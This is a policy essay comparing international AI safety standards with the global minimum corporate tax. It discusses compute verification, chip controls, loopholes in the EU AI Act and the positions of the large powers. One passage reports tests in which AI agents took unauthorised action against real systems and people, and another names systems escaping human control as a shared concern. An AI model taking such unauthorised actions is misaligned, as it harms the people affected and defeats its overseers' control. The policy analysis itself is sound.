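The result is much worse if the developers that escape are the most dangerous ones. Suppose the two of the 20 that escape each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other 18 each have a 1 percent chance. The total risk is then 32 percent, and making the 18 safe lowers it only to 19 percent. These probabilities are invented, but the second case is more realistic because a haven with weak rules would probably attract developers that expect to fail a safety test.

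Tax authorities can also correct a mistake years later by demanding the unpaid tax, whereas nobody can recall a powerful model once people have copied it. Faivre and Cen count the unrestricted release of such a model without safeguards among the harms that governments can't reverse, and argue that in such cases a tax should fall close to the harmful activity. But they note that the probability of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate, so a government would struggle to set the right rate.

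For such models, other states couldn't wait to see whether the haven acted and would have to refuse each model until an accepted regulator had tested it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, similarly recommends testing before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. For frequent harms that spread quickly, it prioritizes prompt response and containment. If a hiring program discriminates, for example, a regulator that acts a year late can still order the company to fix it and compensate the applicants. A backstop modelled on the tax rules would work better for such harms.

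### Checking accounts and checking training runs

The top-up calculation starts from audited accounts that companies already prepare for their investors. A group that left profit out of these accounts to save tax would also look less profitable to its shareholders. Governments have no comparable source for AI training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that American, British and EU policies have all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they use, with no independent technical way to check them.

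Ansari assesses 20 ways in which computer hardware could help. The table shows four of them.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which customers use many chips, and for how long | Misses developers that own their data centres | Now |
| Software that recognises training | Whether a customer is training AI, with 95 percent accuracy in tests | Researchers have not systematically tested it against deliberate disguise | Now, if the customer cooperates |
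| Measurements of power use and heat | Large data centres, including undeclared ones | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation | Now, for rough detection |
| Meters built into chips | How many calculations each chip has done | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |

Billing records are the closest equivalent to audited accounts, because a cloud company needs accurate records to get paid. An international treaty would need stronger evidence, and Ansari concludes that the tools most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

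Even a perfect count of calculations would show only how much computing went into a model, so a regulator would still have to test whether it was dangerous. Few countries are ready to do that testing. The World Internet Conference's report on 24 countries found that most were weaker at evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

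Tax authorities didn't have good information either until country-by-country reporting began. Ansari also argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. International nuclear inspections work to a similar standard. These are good reasons to think verification can improve, but a safety standard adopted now would have to rely heavily on what developers disclose.

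### Developers that can do without the market

The market rule in the previous section works only if a developer's profit in the participating states exceeds the cost of meeting the standard. That may not be true of developers that give their models away, rely on government funding, or keep their best systems for themselves.

If a developer lets anyone download its model for free, France can't threaten it with lost sales of that model. Irwin and colleagues' token tax has the same problem, because companies can run open models on their own machines without buying anything from an AI provider. France could still forbid banks and hospitals from using an untested model, and it could restrict the developer's other products. Neither measure would stop a criminal from downloading a single copy and using it.

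A state-backed developer needs chips, even though it may not need foreign customers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that extends American chip licensing to data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the aim is to limit access to offshore computing power by China and other American adversaries. A country that controls the supply of chips can therefore put pressure on data centres in other countries, which no tax authority could do to a tax haven. But the American rule is meant to hold back rivals and doesn't require anyone to test a model.

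Such pressure also encourages the target to make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. Ansari warns that governments can use chips to regulate AI only while a few companies dominate chip production.

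A developer could keep its best system for itself and sell the software or research it produces, which a rule about selling models would not cover. But such a system can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

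Governments could reach internal systems with a measure modeled on the undertaxed profits rule. Under that rule, France can charge a group's French subsidiary because a sister company in a haven pays too little tax. France could similarly bar all of a developer's products until the developer let inspectors examine the systems it uses internally. Critics could object, as Cui did to the tax rule, that France would be punishing a company for conduct abroad that another government allows. The ban also would not work on a developer with nothing to sell in France.

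### Ways around the EU's AI Act

Companies that want to stay in the EU market may be able to avoid some of the AI Act's duties without moving anywhere. When the minimum tax made low tax rates less useful, governments turned to grants and refundable credits, which the tax barely touches. Under the AI Act, it is companies that would look for gaps of this kind. *Red Teaming AI Policy* sorts the possible methods into three groups:

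| Aim | Possible method | Earlier example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Escape the Act entirely | Have a person formally approve the program's output, then argue that the program is not autonomous enough to count as an AI system | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals because EU rules covered only genetic modification |
| Use an exemption | Present a commercial project as scientific research or open-source software | Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research" under an exemption in whaling rules |
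| Fall into a category with fewer duties | Design the product or the company's role to fit the lighter category | Chrysler designed a car so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules |

A human approver may make little difference to safety, because people tend to rely too much on a computer's advice. The study cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. Given the size of the fines, a company has good reason to follow the wording of the law while avoiding its purpose. But the study found little evidence that companies were already doing this, and most of its examples come from other fields. Regulators and courts could also reject some of these arguments.

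A company might also do the minimum in each market, selling the same model everywhere but giving the full safety documents only to European customers. The *Mapping* study cites this as a reason the EU's AI rules may spread less than its data protection law, which led companies to rebuild their systems. It also cites the counterargument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code may follow it worldwide. A standard that requires changes to the model would therefore spread more widely than one that requires documents.

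Governments would also look for gaps in the rules. A haven that had to enforce safety tests could still attract developers with cheap electricity or subsidised data centres. Such competition is a problem for the minimum tax because it gives away the revenue the tax was meant to protect. It would matter less for AI, since a model trained with subsidised electricity could still have to pass every test.

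### Where the large powers stand

The minimum tax survived the American exemption partly because most large groups have their parent companies outside the United States. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models, so a safety standard that exempted both countries would miss most of the models it was meant to cover.

On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed AI regulation. Business Standard quotes him as rejecting any form of "robust" regulation, but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the word as "globalist". In the first version, he would be rejecting strict American rules as well as international ones. In both versions he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, though he said its "bad elements" needed careful management. His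 government had already planned to ask the other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*.

Xi Jinping, by contrast, called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, judges that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to its confidential models and training methods. A certification system that leaves inspections to national regulators would partly avoid this problem, but other states would then have to trust China's own inspectors.

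Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which the AI Act and the main proposal for certifying states do not cover. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). This could help in an emergency, but it does not set a standard for developers.

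The EU has the strictest binding rules of the three, but it has postponed some of them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment to the AI Act moved the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Chatham House attributes the EU's wider shift towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and the wish for economic growth.

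Other countries could not easily replace these three. The *Mapping* study examined 20 jurisdictions without a leading developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of their relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

The U.S. and Chinese governments do agree on some of the dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies four shared concerns: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control. It also finds growing support for testing models before release and for extra scrutiny of those trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations.

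Agreement on the dangers helps, but governments still differ widely over developers' duties. An American order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it, and it rejects compulsory licensing. The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵ calculations, at least ten times lower than the range in the article.

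Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition of willing states could start without the AI superpowers, and point out that the EU adopted the AI Act despite American opposition. The minimum tax also began this way. But when American multinationals faced the undertaxed profits rule, Congress threatened retaliation and the G7 gave way. A coalition that barred a leading American model from its markets should expect similar threats, and would also deprive its own companies of the model.

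### Twenty-six years

The OECD published its report on harmful tax competition in 1998, and the first countries began to apply the minimum tax in January 2024. Governments lost revenue during those 26 years, but they could still tax the profits companies earned afterwards.

AI changes much faster than corporate taxation. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold in 27 months, the time between the tax agreement of October 2021 and the first application of the tax. If an AI agreement took as long to apply, a model trained with a twentieth of the threshold computing power at signing could have a successor above the threshold by the time the rules took effect. Chip meters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, and the computing power used for training could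 grow at least 2,000-fold in that time if the trend continued.

The full 26 years are probably too pessimistic a guide, because for much of that time governments were not trying to agree on a minimum rate. Individual states can also act much faster than a group. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

A crisis could also speed up coordination. Chatham House thinks a lasting system for governing AI may emerge only when doing nothing is clearly worse politically than coordinating. The 2008 financial crisis pushed governments to act against bank secrecy, but the treaties that havens signed under pressure in 2009 were weak. The 2021 tax agreement went better partly because officials had spent years designing it. So governments that expect to regulate AI only after a crisis still have reason to work out the rules beforehand.

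### The risk of a bad standard

Some critics think an agreement between governments would be more dangerous than a failure to agree. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) ask who would decide what counts as safe, when people disagree about this even within a single country. They argue that limits on what AI can do could restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. They also expect authoritarian states to ignore an agreement or use the talks to weaken international norms. ICLE similarly objects that international tax agreements move power from national governments to less accountable institutions.

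Setting the minimum tax rate a few points too high or too low costs only some revenue or investment. A safety standard could be wrong in a more basic way, requiring expensive tests for minor dangers and none for a serious one, while everyone trusted the certificate. Chatham House warns that talks that need every country's consent, as at the UN, tend to produce whatever the least willing members will accept.

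A narrow standard would reduce these risks. The free speech objection is weak against a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but stronger against tests for manipulation, which governments could use against political opinions they dislike. The objection that authoritarian states will ignore an agreement applies more to an ordinary treaty than to a backstop, because their developers would still have to pass the tests to sell models in participating markets.

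Members would also need a way to correct mistakes in the standard. If changing it required unanimity, as changing the EU's minimum tax directive does, the old standard could stay in force long after researchers had found better tests. Governments could let the standard expire every few years unless they renewed it, but then a state that wanted no standard would only have to block the renewal.
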